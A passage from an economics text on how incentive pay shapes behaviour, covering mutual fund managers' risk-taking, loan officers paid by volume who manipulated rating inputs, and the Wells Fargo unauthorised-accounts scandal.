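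Sirri and Tufano found the same lenient treatment of bad funds in their records for 1987 to 1990, which included 58 funds that had closed. Including them matters because a fund that loses all its clients closes and may drop out of the data, which could make investors look more lenient than they are.

They compare choosing a fund to buying a car. In 1994 the average fund account held about $17,300, and the average new car cost about $18,700. In both cases, households with no special training choose among many options, with advice from advertisers and columnists. Flows responded most strongly to high performance at funds with high fees. These funds tend to spend more on marketing, and a top ranking gives an adviser something to advertise.

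Suppose a $1 billion fund charges 1 per cent a year and stands at the 50th percentile at the end of September. By Sirri and Tufano's estimates, each percentile gained in the top fifth of the ranking brings in new money equal to about 1.6 per cent of the fund's assets. The figure is about 0.17 per cent in the middle three fifths and zero in the bottom fifth. The manager can keep his present portfolio and finish near the 50th percentile, or he can put much of the fund into a few shares, with an even chance of finishing at the 90th percentile or the 10th.

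| Rank in December | New money, compared with finishing 50th | Change in yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | +$211 million | +$2.1 million |
| 50th percentile | 0 | 0 |
| 10th percentile | −$51 million | −$0.5 million |

On average, the bet brings in $80 million of new money and $0.8 million a year in fees. Existing clients gain nothing from it on average and bear the extra risk. By contrast, a fund at the 90th percentile in September can climb only ten more percentiles, and a slide to the 80th would cost it $160 million of new money.

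The bet has a small drawback. Volatility in monthly returns averaged 5 per cent, and each extra percentage point was associated with about 1 per cent less new money, although this estimate was only marginally significant. In the example, that would reduce the $80 million by $10 million.

### Do trailing funds gamble?

The tournament hypothesis holds that if the year's ranking works like a contest with prizes for the top places, funds that are behind at mid-year should take more risk in the second half. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) tested this in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, using 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Mid-year losers raised their volatility more than mid-year winners, and the effect grew stronger as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to results. Chevalier and Ellison (working paper 1995, journal version 1997) compared the shares funds held in September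 and December in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*. They found that funds changed the riskiness of their holdings in the direction that the flow incentive predicted.

The result has been in dispute ever since. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the comparison with daily returns and the effect disappeared. Half a year contains only six monthly returns, so the volatility estimate they give is rough and can be biased. If a fund's return on one day tends to carry over into the next, its monthly volatility rises even though its daily swings are no larger, because the moves add up over the month instead of cancelling out. Busse traced the earlier finding to this day-to-day correlation.

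Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found a different flaw, which he called sorting bias. Ranking funds by their return in June also partly sorts them by the risk they took. After a rising market, for example, the riskier funds tend to be ahead. Unusually high or low risk tends to return towards normal, so the losers' volatility rises relative to the winners' even if no manager responds to the ranking. After a falling market the bias can reverse, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Once Schwarz corrected for it, losers still raised their risk.

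All of this work concentrated on the funds that were behind. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, argue that the leader is the one who should change how much risk it takes. In their model, equally able managers choose their risk in each of two periods, up to a maximum, and only the fund with the highest total return wins anything. With three or more funds, everyone takes the maximum risk from the start, so those who fall behind can't take more. The leader can "lock in" by cutting risk to zero, but this is worthwhile only if the lead is large enough.

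The size of the lead matters because the leader has to beat the best of several rivals. A manager barely ahead of two rivals has a one in four chance of winning if he takes no further risk, because both of them must lose ground. If he takes the same risk as they do, his chance is slightly better than one in three. With a lead of one standard deviation of a rival's return, he wins about 71 per cent of the time by taking no further risk and 63 per cent by matching theirs. Against a single rival, taking no further risk is always better, which is why older models with two funds missed the effect of the lead's size.

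Chen and colleagues tested this on daily returns for American share funds from 1999 to 2022, a sample of 58,419 fund-years. These funds still had a reason to compete, since those in the top 5 per cent grew by nearly 12 per cent from new money in the following year. Funds in the top fifth at the end of June cut their annual volatility in the second half by 0.421 percentage points more than funds in the middle did. Each additional point by which a leading fund exceeded the cut-off for the top fifth was associated with a further cut of about 0.63 points. The median leader was 1.53 points above the cut-off and only one in twenty was more than 3.35 points above it, so the 10-point lead that Chen and colleagues use as an illustration is very rare. A fund 3.35 points above it would cut its volatility by about 1.1 points more than the median leader, when the average fund's volatility was 20 per cent.

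Contrary to the model's prediction, the trailing funds also cut their volatility, by 0.337 points more than the middle group, and those furthest behind cut it most. The gap between losers' and winners' changes in volatility, which started the debate, was therefore less than a tenth of a point in these data. Some of the fall at both ends may be a version of Schwarz's problem, because funds with extreme results often took unusual risks to begin with. Chen and colleagues reply that distance from the middle mattered noticeably more for leaders than for trailing funds, which suggests that at least the leaders cut their volatility deliberately.

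Managers who are far behind may worry more about their jobs than about the ranking. According to the 2024 survey, Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele found that poor performers reduced risk when the danger of dismissal was the stronger concern and increased it when pay incentives were stronger. Investors may also have changed how they respond to performance. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives*, first posted in 2010 and last revised in 2019, reports that flows became less sensitive to high performance after 2000, and that low-ranked funds stopped taking more risk towards the end of each year. This change fits the dates of the studies fairly well, since Brown and colleagues used data up to 1991 and Chen and colleagues used data starting in 1999, but it doesn't resolve Busse's objection to the measurement itself.

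The evidence that mid-ranked funds have gambled in recent decades is therefore weak, though their fees still give them an incentive to do so. Clients don't seem to benefit when funds do shift their risk. Huang, Sialm and Zhang, cited in the survey, found that funds whose risk levels varied over time performed worse than others.

### What managers are paid for

The adviser collects the fee, but the portfolio manager who chooses the shares is usually an employee on a salary and bonus. Fund flows affect the manager's choices only if the adviser passes on the incentive they create. The rule against one-sided performance fees does not cover what the adviser pays its own staff, so the manager's bonus can be as one-sided as a hedge fund's fee.

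Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan (2019) argue in *Do Portfolio Manager Contracts Contract Portfolio Management?* that bonuses affect managers' risk-taking more than the contest for flows does. A typical bonus starts when the fund beats a benchmark, such as a share index, and the manager pays nothing if it falls short. Extra volatility is worth most to him when the fund is level with the benchmark, because if it is 15 points ahead in June he will probably get the bonus anyway, and if it is 15 points behind he probably won't get it whatever he does.

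Lee and colleagues found that, in a sample of 3,265 American funds, managers close to their benchmark at mid-year raised their risk most. Funds that had named a clear benchmark for the manager's pay shifted risk more than any others, and they found no such shift among funds without performance-based pay. Distance from the benchmark also predicted changes in risk better than the flow incentive did. Managers with their own money in the fund shifted risk less. A test that only compares winners with losers could easily miss the increase in risk near the benchmark, because the managers with the most to gain from taking more risk are in between.

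Since 2005 the SEC has required mutual funds to describe how their managers' pay is set. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2019), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, read these descriptions for more than 4,500 funds from 2006 to 2011. In 79.0 per cent of funds the bonus depended explicitly on investment performance. Advisers measured performance over periods ranging from one quarter to ten years, with an average of three years. About half the funds linked the bonus to the adviser's overall profits, and only 19.6 per cent mentioned the fund's assets. Assets were the sole basis for the bonus in 0.9 per cent of cases.

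Earnings records, however, suggest that managers' pay depends more on fund size than on returns. Cen, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Fund Flows and Income Risk of Fund Managers*, matched the names of American fund managers to confidential Census Bureau data on what employers paid them from 2000 to 2014. Managers of larger funds earned more, and the first version of the paper found no link between pay and returns after accounting for fund size. In a February 2024 revision, assets still mainly determined pay, but returns also had a direct effect on bonuses.

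A one-standard-deviation increase in flows was independently associated with 6 per cent higher pay, while large outflows made a manager 4 percentage points more likely to change jobs and take a substantial pay cut. To test whether assets drove pay, rather than both reflecting skill, Cen and colleagues used changes in fund size that came from shifts in other institutions' demand for shares. These changes were outside managers' control but still affected their pay.

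The disclosures and the earnings data can both be accurate. Funds must disclose the criteria for a bonus but not the amount, and many don't give the weights. An earlier version of the study by Ma and colleagues (2012) quotes the disclosure for a group of Vanguard funds, which listed three-year performance as one of several factors in the bonus, but readers could not tell how much good performance would add. The disclosures also understate the role of assets, because half the funds paid bonuses out of the adviser's profits or in line with them, and those profits come largely from a percentage fee on assets. Cen and colleagues suspect that the disclosures also serve as marketing, since a fund has an incentive to tell investors that its manager does well only when they do.

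Another reason is how the statistics are read. Suppose a fund beats its rivals by 5 per cent and so attracts new money worth 20 per cent of its assets. If the manager's pay depends only on assets, it will rise entirely because of his good return. But a comparison of managers with equal assets would show no effect of returns on pay. Bai, Ma, Mullally and Tang, who also used Census earnings, found that an extra 1 per cent a year of abnormal return raised the average manager's pay by 5.3 per cent when measured over three years and by 7.8 per cent over five. Ma, Tang and Wang report that these rewards existed mainly because good returns bring in new clients, and so more fees for the adviser.

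Basing managers' pay on fund assets is still a poor substitute for basing it on returns. A fund also grows when its adviser advertises more or when the public is buying shares in general, and neither is good evidence of how well the manager has done. Under the informativeness principle, an employer should remove such influences from pay. But Cen and colleagues found that the part of flows common to many funds affected managers' base salaries, while the part specific to a fund affected their bonuses. Managers therefore have a reason to guard against withdrawals even when their clients would prefer a higher return. In separate work, three of the four researchers found that managers do tilt their portfolios for this reason, sacrificing some performance.

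### Bonus thresholds in Norway

Neither disclosures nor tax and employment records contain the bonus formula itself. Bienz, Bonelli and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes, Risk Taking and Incentives*, obtained the formulas from four Norwegian asset management firms, along with the results of 37 managers between 2011 and 2015. Most of the bonuses for active share funds depended on the information ratio:

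information ratio = (fund return − benchmark return) / tracking error

Tracking error is the volatility of the difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's. A manager who beats the benchmark by 2 per cent with a tracking error of 4 per cent has an information ratio of 0.5. If he doubles all his bets, his expected margin rises to 4 per cent and his tracking error to 8 per cent, so the ratio is still 0.5. Dividing by tracking error therefore removes the reward for making the same bets larger.

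A bonus based on the information ratio can still tempt a manager who is already behind to take more risk. Suppose a manager needs any positive ratio to earn a bonus, trails his benchmark by 2 per cent in June and has no particular skill. If his tracking error for the rest of the year is 2 per cent, he has a 16 per cent chance of finishing ahead of the benchmark. If he raises it to 4 per cent, the chance is 31 per cent.

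The Norwegian managers do not seem to have done this. The information ratios of those who were short of the bonus threshold at mid-year fell further by December, with no significant change in tracking error. Bienz and colleagues compared each manager with himself at other times, so a permanent lack of skill cannot explain the result. They conclude that managers tried to raise their returns to reach the threshold and did worse as a result. They may be right, but they observed returns, not intentions, and an investment idea that failed for a whole year would produce much the same returns.

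Several features of the contracts may have discouraged gambling. Many portfolio mandates set a maximum tracking error. The firms paid only about half of each bonus immediately and kept the rest in a "bonus bank" for the next three years, where it usually depended on later performance. Only one of the firms combined the information ratio with a one-year measurement period. Another used a two-year period, and another used a three-year period.

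Managers who could earn more from measured results generally had higher information ratios. This evidence is weaker because the bonus formulas hardly changed over time, so the comparison is mostly between firms, and a firm with generous bonuses may simply attract better managers. Larger bonuses were also associated with lower tracking error and higher overall volatility, but neither finding persisted for individual bonuses when Bienz and colleagues excluded the firm that paid according to its own profits.

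Information ratios were lower where qualitative goals carried more weight, but this does not necessarily mean the contract was flawed. The firms said they included such goals because managers paid only for investment results would neglect shared work, which is the multitask problem. If the goals lead managers to shift some effort to that work, the measured ratio should fall slightly.

### Longer evaluation periods

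A one-year target encourages a manager to avoid investments that may take three years to pay off, and so does the threat of withdrawals. *Contract Evaluation Horizon and Fund Performance* (2025) reports that fund families can shield managers from this pressure by tying their pay to long-term results. Managers on such contracts were more likely to make long-term investments, and they outperformed managers evaluated over shorter periods.

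Clients can still leave, and the fund family must then raise cash to pay them. Long-horizon contracts were more common in families with patient investors and enough resources to absorb temporary withdrawals. Some of the better performance may therefore come from patient clients, and a family whose clients chase rankings might not get the same benefit from the same contract. Ma and colleagues had found little evidence that any particular pay arrangement led to better results later.

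Managers can also change their funds' risk in the final months of a longer measurement period. Lee and colleagues examined a two-year period, treating the first eighteen months as the record and the last six as the time to respond, and found the same shift in risk by managers close to their benchmark. How much income a manager expects after the period ends may matter more than the period's length.

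Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino (2026), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers*, studied 1,573 funds that charged one-sided performance fees between 2001 and 2010. The funds were in Europe and offshore centres, where the law allows such fees. Three quarters of them had to beat a risky benchmark, such as a share index, while the rest only had to meet a fixed hurdle or a similar condition. For each extra dollar of return, the average fund with a risky benchmark could expect 8.5 cents in performance fees for the current period and 20.2 cents in later fees from the money it kept and attracted. The average for the other funds was 5.8 cents in current performance fees and 24.5 cents in later fees. Rewards were therefore more short-term for the funds judged against a risky benchmark.

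Among the funds with risky benchmarks, immediate incentives raised risk less when the long-term incentives from later fees were stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in the immediate incentive raised the volatility of a fund's bets against its benchmark by 0.065 standard deviations when its long-term incentives were in the bottom quarter, and by 0.005 when they were in the top quarter. Even the larger effect is small, and Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino found no reliable effect on returns. They measured the fees paid to fund companies, so an employee whose bonus depends only on this year may respond more strongly. An adviser that wants to use annual targets safely has to give the manager a stake in later years, and fund flows provide one only while he expects to keep his job.

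## Loan officers paid by the volume they lend

A bank's loan officer usually has even less of a stake in later results than a fund manager does. The officer gathers facts about an applicant, judges the risk, and decides or recommends whether to lend. Another department then looks after the loan. Many banks pay officers a salary plus a bonus for the number or value of new loans, and officers earn the bonus before anyone knows which borrowers will default. An officer whose loan goes bad keeps the bonus and could rarely afford to cover the loss.

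The bank also has difficulty checking the officer's work. It can verify hard information, such as a tax return or an outside agency's credit score. Soft information, such as an impression from an interview that the owner doesn't understand the firm's accounts, reaches the bank only if the officer passes it on. A default doesn't prove carelessness either, because careful officers' borrowers also default in a recession. In *Loan Prospecting*, Heider and Inderst (2012) treat the job as a multitask problem in which officers must both find borrowers and report honestly on them. In their model, stronger competition makes finding borrowers more important, so banks lower their lending standards and sometimes ignore soft information altogether.

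Research on loan officers can show cause and effect more clearly than comparisons between fund firms, because in one study the researchers assigned the officers' pay at random.

### Changing only the pay

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, working paper 2011, journal version 2015) reports an experiment with about 200 loan officers from Indian banks, who had a median of ten years' experience. The officers reviewed applications that a large lender had already processed for unsecured small-business loans of $3,000 to $10,000. Sales agents collect the information for such loans and loan officers never meet the customer, so the experiment did not include selling or interviewing.

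In each session an officer judged six applications. Four came from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted, and one from an applicant the lender had turned down. The officers did not know this mix. Their pay for each decision, in rupees, followed one of three schemes. The last two columns show what an officer would earn in a whole session by approving everything or by making no mistakes, counting the applicant the lender turned down as a bad loan:

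| Scheme | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Decline | Approve all six | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bonus | 20 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Bonus and penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Volume pay | 20 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 80 |

Under the weak bonus, an officer who cared only about money would approve a loan if the chance of repayment was above one half. Under the bonus and penalty, he would approve it if the chance was above two thirds. Under volume pay, he would approve every loan without opening the file. Sessions lasted about an hour, and the researchers set average earnings at about one and a half times the median officer's hourly wage.

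| Result | Weak bonus | Bonus and penalty | Volume pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Later defaulters turned down | 28% | 39% | 19% |
| Correct decisions overall | 64% | 64% | 65% |

Volume pay raised approvals by about 8 percentage points after statistical adjustment. It had almost no effect on the share of correct decisions, but that measure is misleading. An officer who approved all six applications would have been right 67 per cent of the time, more often than the experienced officers were under any pay scheme. The measure also counts all mistakes equally, although a default can cost the bank most of the loan, while turning away a good borrower costs it only the profit.

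The bonus with a penalty raised the lender's profit by $149 to $176 per approved loan, on a median loan of about $6,400. Volume pay had no reliable effect on profit in the full sample. In the sessions where officers had to pay for information, volume pay reduced profit by $166 per approved loan compared with the weak bonus. These loans carried interest of 15 to 30 per cent a year, so even lax lending made money on average. A lender with lower margins could absorb fewer bad loans.

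In some sessions, Cole and colleagues measured effort by giving officers Rs 108 and charging them Rs 3 for each section of a file they viewed beyond the basic details. Officers kept whatever they did not spend. They spent about Rs 2 per application under the weak bonus and Rs 0.8 to 1.2 more under the bonus and penalty, enough to view roughly one more section for every three applications. The paper labels these figures as sections in one table and as money spent in another, but only rupees fit its other results. Volume pay did not significantly reduce effort compared with the weak bonus, so the researchers' conclusion that volume pay leads to low effort holds only in comparison with the bonus and penalty.

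Officers on volume pay still turned down 16 per cent of applications, giving up Rs 20 each time. Cole and colleagues attribute this partly to concern for reputation and career. Under the weak bonus, officers from private banks, where promotion is probably faster, spent more on information than those from state banks, but volume pay eliminated the difference. If ambition explains their extra care, the volume bonus outweighed it, at least during an hour-long laboratory session.

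### Volume pay at an American bank

In 2005, one of the largest US commercial banks tested volume pay in its New England small-business unit. Agarwal and Ben-David (working paper 2014, journal version 2018) studied the pilot in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*. The unit's officers had always received a fixed salary. For about half of them, the bank cut the salary by a fifth and added a bonus based half on the dollar value of new loans, a quarter on their number and a quarter on the speed of decisions. It also asked these officers to look for new customers.

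A merger had left the bank with two computer systems for personnel records, and it chose the officers whose records were on one of them for the pilot. Agarwal and Ben-David had data on more than 30,000 applications and 130 officers in 2004 and 2005. They compared the change in the pilot group between the two years with the change among the other officers, which removes the effects of anything that affected the whole unit. In 2004 the two groups had received similar applications and made similar loans.

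The pilot brought in hardly any new applications. Agarwal and Ben-David's tests show an increase of at most 0.7 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero, although their abstract says the officers attracted new applications. Instead, the officers approved more of the applications they already had. Loans per officer rose by about 31 per cent and the average loan size by about 15 per cent. In the pilot group, 17.4 per cent of loans were larger than the customer had requested, compared with about 3.5 per cent elsewhere.

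Within a year, 5.2 per cent of the pilot group's loans were at least 90 days overdue, against 4.2 per cent of the others, a relative difference of 24 per cent. After adjustment for the officer, industry and month, the gap was 1.2 percentage points on a base of 4.3 per cent, or 28 per cent. The additional loans were probably much worse than these averages. If the bank made 131 loans instead of 100, and the original 100 still defaulted at 4.3 per cent, the other 31 must have defaulted at about 9 per cent to bring the average up to 5.5. The 9 per cent figure is probably too high, because part of the increase came from larger loans to people the bank would have accepted anyway.

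The bank had two safeguards. Officers lost their bonus if reviewers found more than 5 per cent of their approvals unsatisfactory. A branch committee also had to approve each loan, and the branch manager on it had a personal interest in good credit decisions. Neither prevented the rise in defaults, probably because the reviewers and the manager both depended on what the officer told them. In early 2006 the risk-management division, which checked default rates every month, reported that defaults were higher than expected, and the bank put everyone back on a fixed salary.

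The pilot changed the officers' duties as well as their pay, so its results alone cannot show that the bonus caused the rise in approvals. But the bonus is the likelier cause, because approvals also rose in the Indian experiment, where only pay changed, and the American officers did little of the new work of finding customers. It is less certain that the bank lost money, since it also earned interest on the additional loans.

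### Officers' own view of the risk

An officer paid by volume might knowingly approve a bad loan, or might come to believe it is a good one. The second would be worse for the bank, which relies on officers' ratings to judge the risk of its lending and may pass their optimism on to its supervisors.

The Indian officers rated every application from 0 to 100. The ratings had no effect on their pay, and the researchers told them that nobody would review the scores. Volume pay raised the ratings by 0.145 standard deviations, or about 2 points. Cole and colleagues suggest that officers paid by volume may look less carefully and so find fewer faults, may not want to be seen approving a loan they have rated poorly, or may persuade themselves that a loan they want to approve is safe.

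However, the effect may not exist. Each officer worked under several schemes and many officers rated each loan, so the researchers could also compare the same officers and the same loans across schemes. This comparison showed an increase of 0.006 standard deviations, which is practically zero, and it is the more precise of the two estimates. Cole and colleagues still present distorted perception as one of their main findings.

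At the American bank, the officers' average risk ratings did not change during the pilot, but the ratings had less influence on decisions. A rating one point worse on a ten-point scale reduced the chance of approval by 2.4 percentage points under fixed salaries, but by only 0.8 points in the pilot. Outside credit scores had nearly twice as much influence as before. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers approved applicants who looked good on paper and ignored unfavourable soft information. Nobody can observe soft information directly, so they infer this from the rise in defaults among loans that looked no worse on paper.

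The ratings also stopped predicting which of the pilot group's loans would default. Officers may have stopped gathering the information they used to gather about applicants, or stopped recording it. A statistical model that the researchers fitted to the bank's 2004 loans also failed to predict the pilot group's defaults, mainly for loans larger than the customer had requested. The bank had made few such loans in 2004, so the model was fitted to little data on them.

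Agarwal and Ben-David have changed their interpretation of the pilot. In the first version of their paper, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), they emphasised that officers had gained influence over approvals. The estimated effects on lending did not change, so the increase in loans and defaults is better established than either explanation for it.

Making officers personally responsible for lending decisions can also make their ratings more informative. In 2002 and 2003, many Chinese banks gave individual officers the authority to make these decisions. In *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015) found that one bank's internal ratings predicted loan outcomes better after the change. Personal responsibility gives officers a reason to investigate borrowers, something a volume bonus discourages.

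### Entering the data until they pass

If loan officers misuse their discretion, a bank can remove it and have a computer approve or reject loans using only hard information. A large European bank did this for consumer loans. Its officers entered the customer's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24. The system rejected any application rated worse than the cutoff. Officers could not overrule it, but they could change the details and request a new rating.

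An officer's bonus could reach 25 per cent of salary and depended on the volume and terms of new loans, but not on defaults. The fee for getting a loan approved was about 20 times the gain from improving its rating by one notch, so the pass mark mattered far more to the officer than the exact rating. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt for each application. A rarely used risk-management system stored every attempt, but most officers did not know this.

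Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, obtained those records for 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010. One of them shows how an officer dealt with a customer who wanted to borrow €4,000 on 4 May 2009, when the pass mark was 11:

| Time | Monthly income entered | Debts entered | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
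| 4.14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4.15 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passes, but officer withdraws it |
| 4.15 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4.16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer grants the loan |

The officer seems to have tried a more honest figure for the debts, seen it fail, and gone back to the one that worked.

Such retries were concentrated among applications that had narrowly failed. Until the end of 2008 the pass mark was 14, and applications first rated 12 went through the system 1.93 times on average. In January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the mark to 11. Applications first rated 12 now failed, and their average rose to 2.76 attempts. The average hardly changed for those first rated 11 or better, which passed under both rules. About 16 per cent of the applications that failed on the first attempt had a passing rating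 by the last.

Among loans that only just passed, those that had needed more than two attempts defaulted more often than others with the same final rating. That should not happen if officers were only correcting honest mistakes. Under the old mark, 12.15 per cent of loans with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09 per cent of those with one or two. Under the new mark, the figures were 10.11 and 7.83 per cent. At better ratings, where officers had no need to cheat, Berg and colleagues found no significant difference.

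The details of the changes also point to manipulation. Defaults were more common when officers made their attempts in quick succession, and when they had reduced the customer's reported debts or costs. An officer needs documents to add income or assets, but can lower a customer's reported debts by leaving some out. After granting loans, the bank checked the paperwork for only a random sample.

In the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues estimate that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity (yearly profit as a share of shareholders' capital) by 1.5 percentage points.

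All the officers had the same kind of bonus, so the study cannot show how officers on fixed salaries would have behaved. But officers with weak sales manipulated figures more towards the end of the year, which suggests that pay or targets were behind much of the manipulation. Some officers might also have altered a figure to help a customer, but that motive would not explain the timing.

### Bonuses that arrive late or can be lost

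Regulators have tried to make bankers more careful by delaying their bonuses. The Indian experiment tested delay by paying officers their bonus immediately in some sessions and the same amount 90 days later in others. When paid immediately under the bonus and penalty, officers spent Rs 0.79 more per application on information than they did under an immediate weak bonus. When paid 90 days later, they spent only Rs 0.03 more, so the delay removed nearly all the extra effort.

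This effect is surprisingly large, because at ordinary interest rates money due in three months is worth only a few per cent less than money today, so delaying a bonus that long should barely reduce effort. Cole and colleagues suggest that some officers were impatient, short of cash, or worried that they might leave their employer before payment. Officers who doubt that they will receive a bonus will respond weakly to it, even if it is large.

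Delaying payment also seemed to weaken the harmful incentive of volume pay. Loans made under immediate volume pay earned the lender $166 less than those made under the immediate weak bonus. When volume pay was delayed, officers approved about as many loans, but the shortfall was $55. The difference between the two shortfalls is of borderline statistical significance. If it is real, delay weakens both good and bad bonuses, so whether it helps depends on which kind a bank uses.

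The experiment measured the downside of making officers wait for their bonuses, but not the benefit of having better information about their work. Legal deferral rules hold bonuses back for years so that they can be reduced if losses emerge. In the experiment, the researchers knew from the start which borrowers had defaulted, so the 90-day wait revealed nothing new.

Cole and colleagues also tested something close to a clawback. They gave some officers on the bonus and penalty scheme Rs 200 at the start of a session, which they could lose through bad decisions. That was enough to cover the worst possible result, approving both bad loans and rejecting all four good ones. These officers spent more on information and approved slightly fewer loans than others on the same scheme, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the lender's profit did not clearly improve. A real bank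 could hardly ask for a large enough stake, because the median loan in the experiment was larger than the median officer's yearly income.

### Traders and executives

Berg and colleagues compare the loan officers with the traders who rigged LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark calculated from figures that banks submitted. In both cases, ordinary employees altered numbers that were supposed to be objective. The comparison reasonably extends to any job in which people supply the figures that determine their own pay.

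Penalties are less likely to work as well for traders. More than 90 per cent of the defaults on the Indian lender's loans occurred within five months, so an employer could soon tell good decisions from bad ones. A trader who sells insurance against rare events, like the unskilled fund manager in Foster and Young's example, may show profits for ten years before taking a loss. A penalty for losses would do little to deter him if he expected to leave before then.

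Unlike loan officers, executives also often own shares in the bank, so they lose money when its value falls, and researchers can't assign their pay at random. Studies disagree on whether performance pay makes executives take more risk. Cole and colleagues cite a suggestion by Acharya, Litov and Sepe that these studies may conflict because they leave out the pay of ordinary staff. A bank with a cautious chief executive can still be risky if its loan officers earn more by lending more.

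Executives also set the officers' sales targets. When the European bank tightened its pass mark in January 2009 to get safer loans, its managers left each officer's target unchanged. The officers had to make as many loans as before to a much smaller group of acceptable customers, and many responded by changing the data.

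## Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, raised its branches' sales targets nearly every year until 2013. By about 2010, many of its managers thought the branches could not meet them by selling products that customers wanted. Thousands of employees made up the shortfall by opening accounts that customers didn't need or had never agreed to.

Most of the evidence comes from three documents. The *Consent Order* (2016) contains findings by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. The bank neither admitted nor denied them. Wells Fargo's independent directors commissioned the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), for which a law firm interviewed 100 people. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of February 2020, the bank admitted a detailed statement of facts, and prosecutors agreed not to bring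 charges if it kept to the terms.

The directors had an interest in how their report divided the blame. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that the directors published the report two weeks before shareholders voted on their re-election, and that a leading voting adviser had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw it. The facts the bank later admitted support much of the report's criticism of executives, but they don't establish how much the directors should have known.

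### How the target reached the branches

Wells Fargo told investors that its primary strategy was cross-selling, which means selling additional products to existing customers. Every quarter it published the average number of products per household, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013. Its branch division, the Community Bank, brought in more than half of the company's revenue.

The division's leaders set yearly sales goals and passed them down to regions and branches. Staff called these "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Each year's goal started from the previous year's sales, including accounts that nobody used. Suppose a branch sells 100 products, of which customers want 90, and its goal rises by 5 per cent a year. If demand stays the same, the branch must sell 15 unwanted products in the second year and about 20 in the third, twice as many as in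 the first year, even though the goal has risen by only about a tenth.

Wells Fargo's directors describe how sales pressure passed from one level to the next. Daily and monthly reports ranked regions and districts by sales, and employees could check their own scorecards at any time. Managers in Arizona held several calls a day about results. In Los Angeles, district managers in costumes formed two lines, and branch managers ran between them to report their sales on a whiteboard. Daily targets rose every January, so bankers held back accounts in December, much like Holmström's salesperson who saves her next sale for the following month. Sales made up a third of the bonus requirements for district managers and 20 to 25 per cent for more senior ones, so each level had a reason to push the one below.

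### Small bonuses and the fear of dismissal

The bonuses were modest. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250. The bonus rose to $500 for eleven sales a day and $800 for thirteen. With about 60 working days in a quarter, going from nine to eleven a day took about 120 more sales, and each additional sale paid the banker about $2.

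Losing their jobs would have cost employees far more. After 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to sales, and many employees believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their goals. Some did lose their jobs for this reason, although the directors could not establish how many.

Wells Fargo set sales goals that its own leaders expected half the regions to miss, so missing a goal was poor evidence of laziness, and working hard did little to protect bankers from dismissal. In Mirrlees's theory, by contrast, the threat of rare but severe punishment can work well because an agent who works hard has little to fear. A Wells Fargo banker might fake sales if she thought the bank was less likely to catch her than to dismiss her for missing the goal. Higher pay would not make her more honest, because she would lose the same job either way.

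However, dismissal for dishonesty was the worse of the two, because a person with a known record of fraud would struggle to find work at another bank. American banks must insure against fraud by their staff, and the insurance does not cover people with such a record.

### What employees did

Bankers received credit for a new account only if it held a minimum deposit, $100 in one case. Some opened accounts without customers' knowledge and moved the customers' own money into them, a practice known as "simulated funding". Others created PINs for debit cards that customers had not requested, because the bank rewarded online banking enrolments, which required an active card. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts.

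Wells Fargo had tried to avoid the multitask problem by measuring quality as well as volume, but employees could falsify the quality measures too. The deposit requirement led employees to simulate customers' funding of new accounts. Customer surveys led them to enter false phone numbers so that the bank could not reach people who might complain. From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if customers put money into fewer than 85 per cent of new accounts. The bank's head in Arizona told one manager to stay above the minimum, by then 87.5 per cent, but not to aim for 100, because that would mean missing sales.

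### The scale, and what the accounts earned

Consultants hired by the bank looked for suspicious patterns in accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015. They found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised, about 2.1 million in all, according to the CFPB. Some were probably legitimate. In August 2017 the bank raised its estimate to about 3.5 million, after extending the search to cover January 2009 to September 2016. In 2020 it admitted opening "millions" of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products since 2002, but nobody has produced an exact count.

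Between 2011 and 2016, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300, almost all of them from branches. In its charges against former executives, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, alleged that hundreds of thousands of employees took part in some form of misconduct.

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay penalties of $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and $50 million to Los Angeles (CFPB, 2016). It agreed to pay another $3 billion in a 2020 settlement, of which $500 million went to investors, according to the FDIC's Office of Inspector General.

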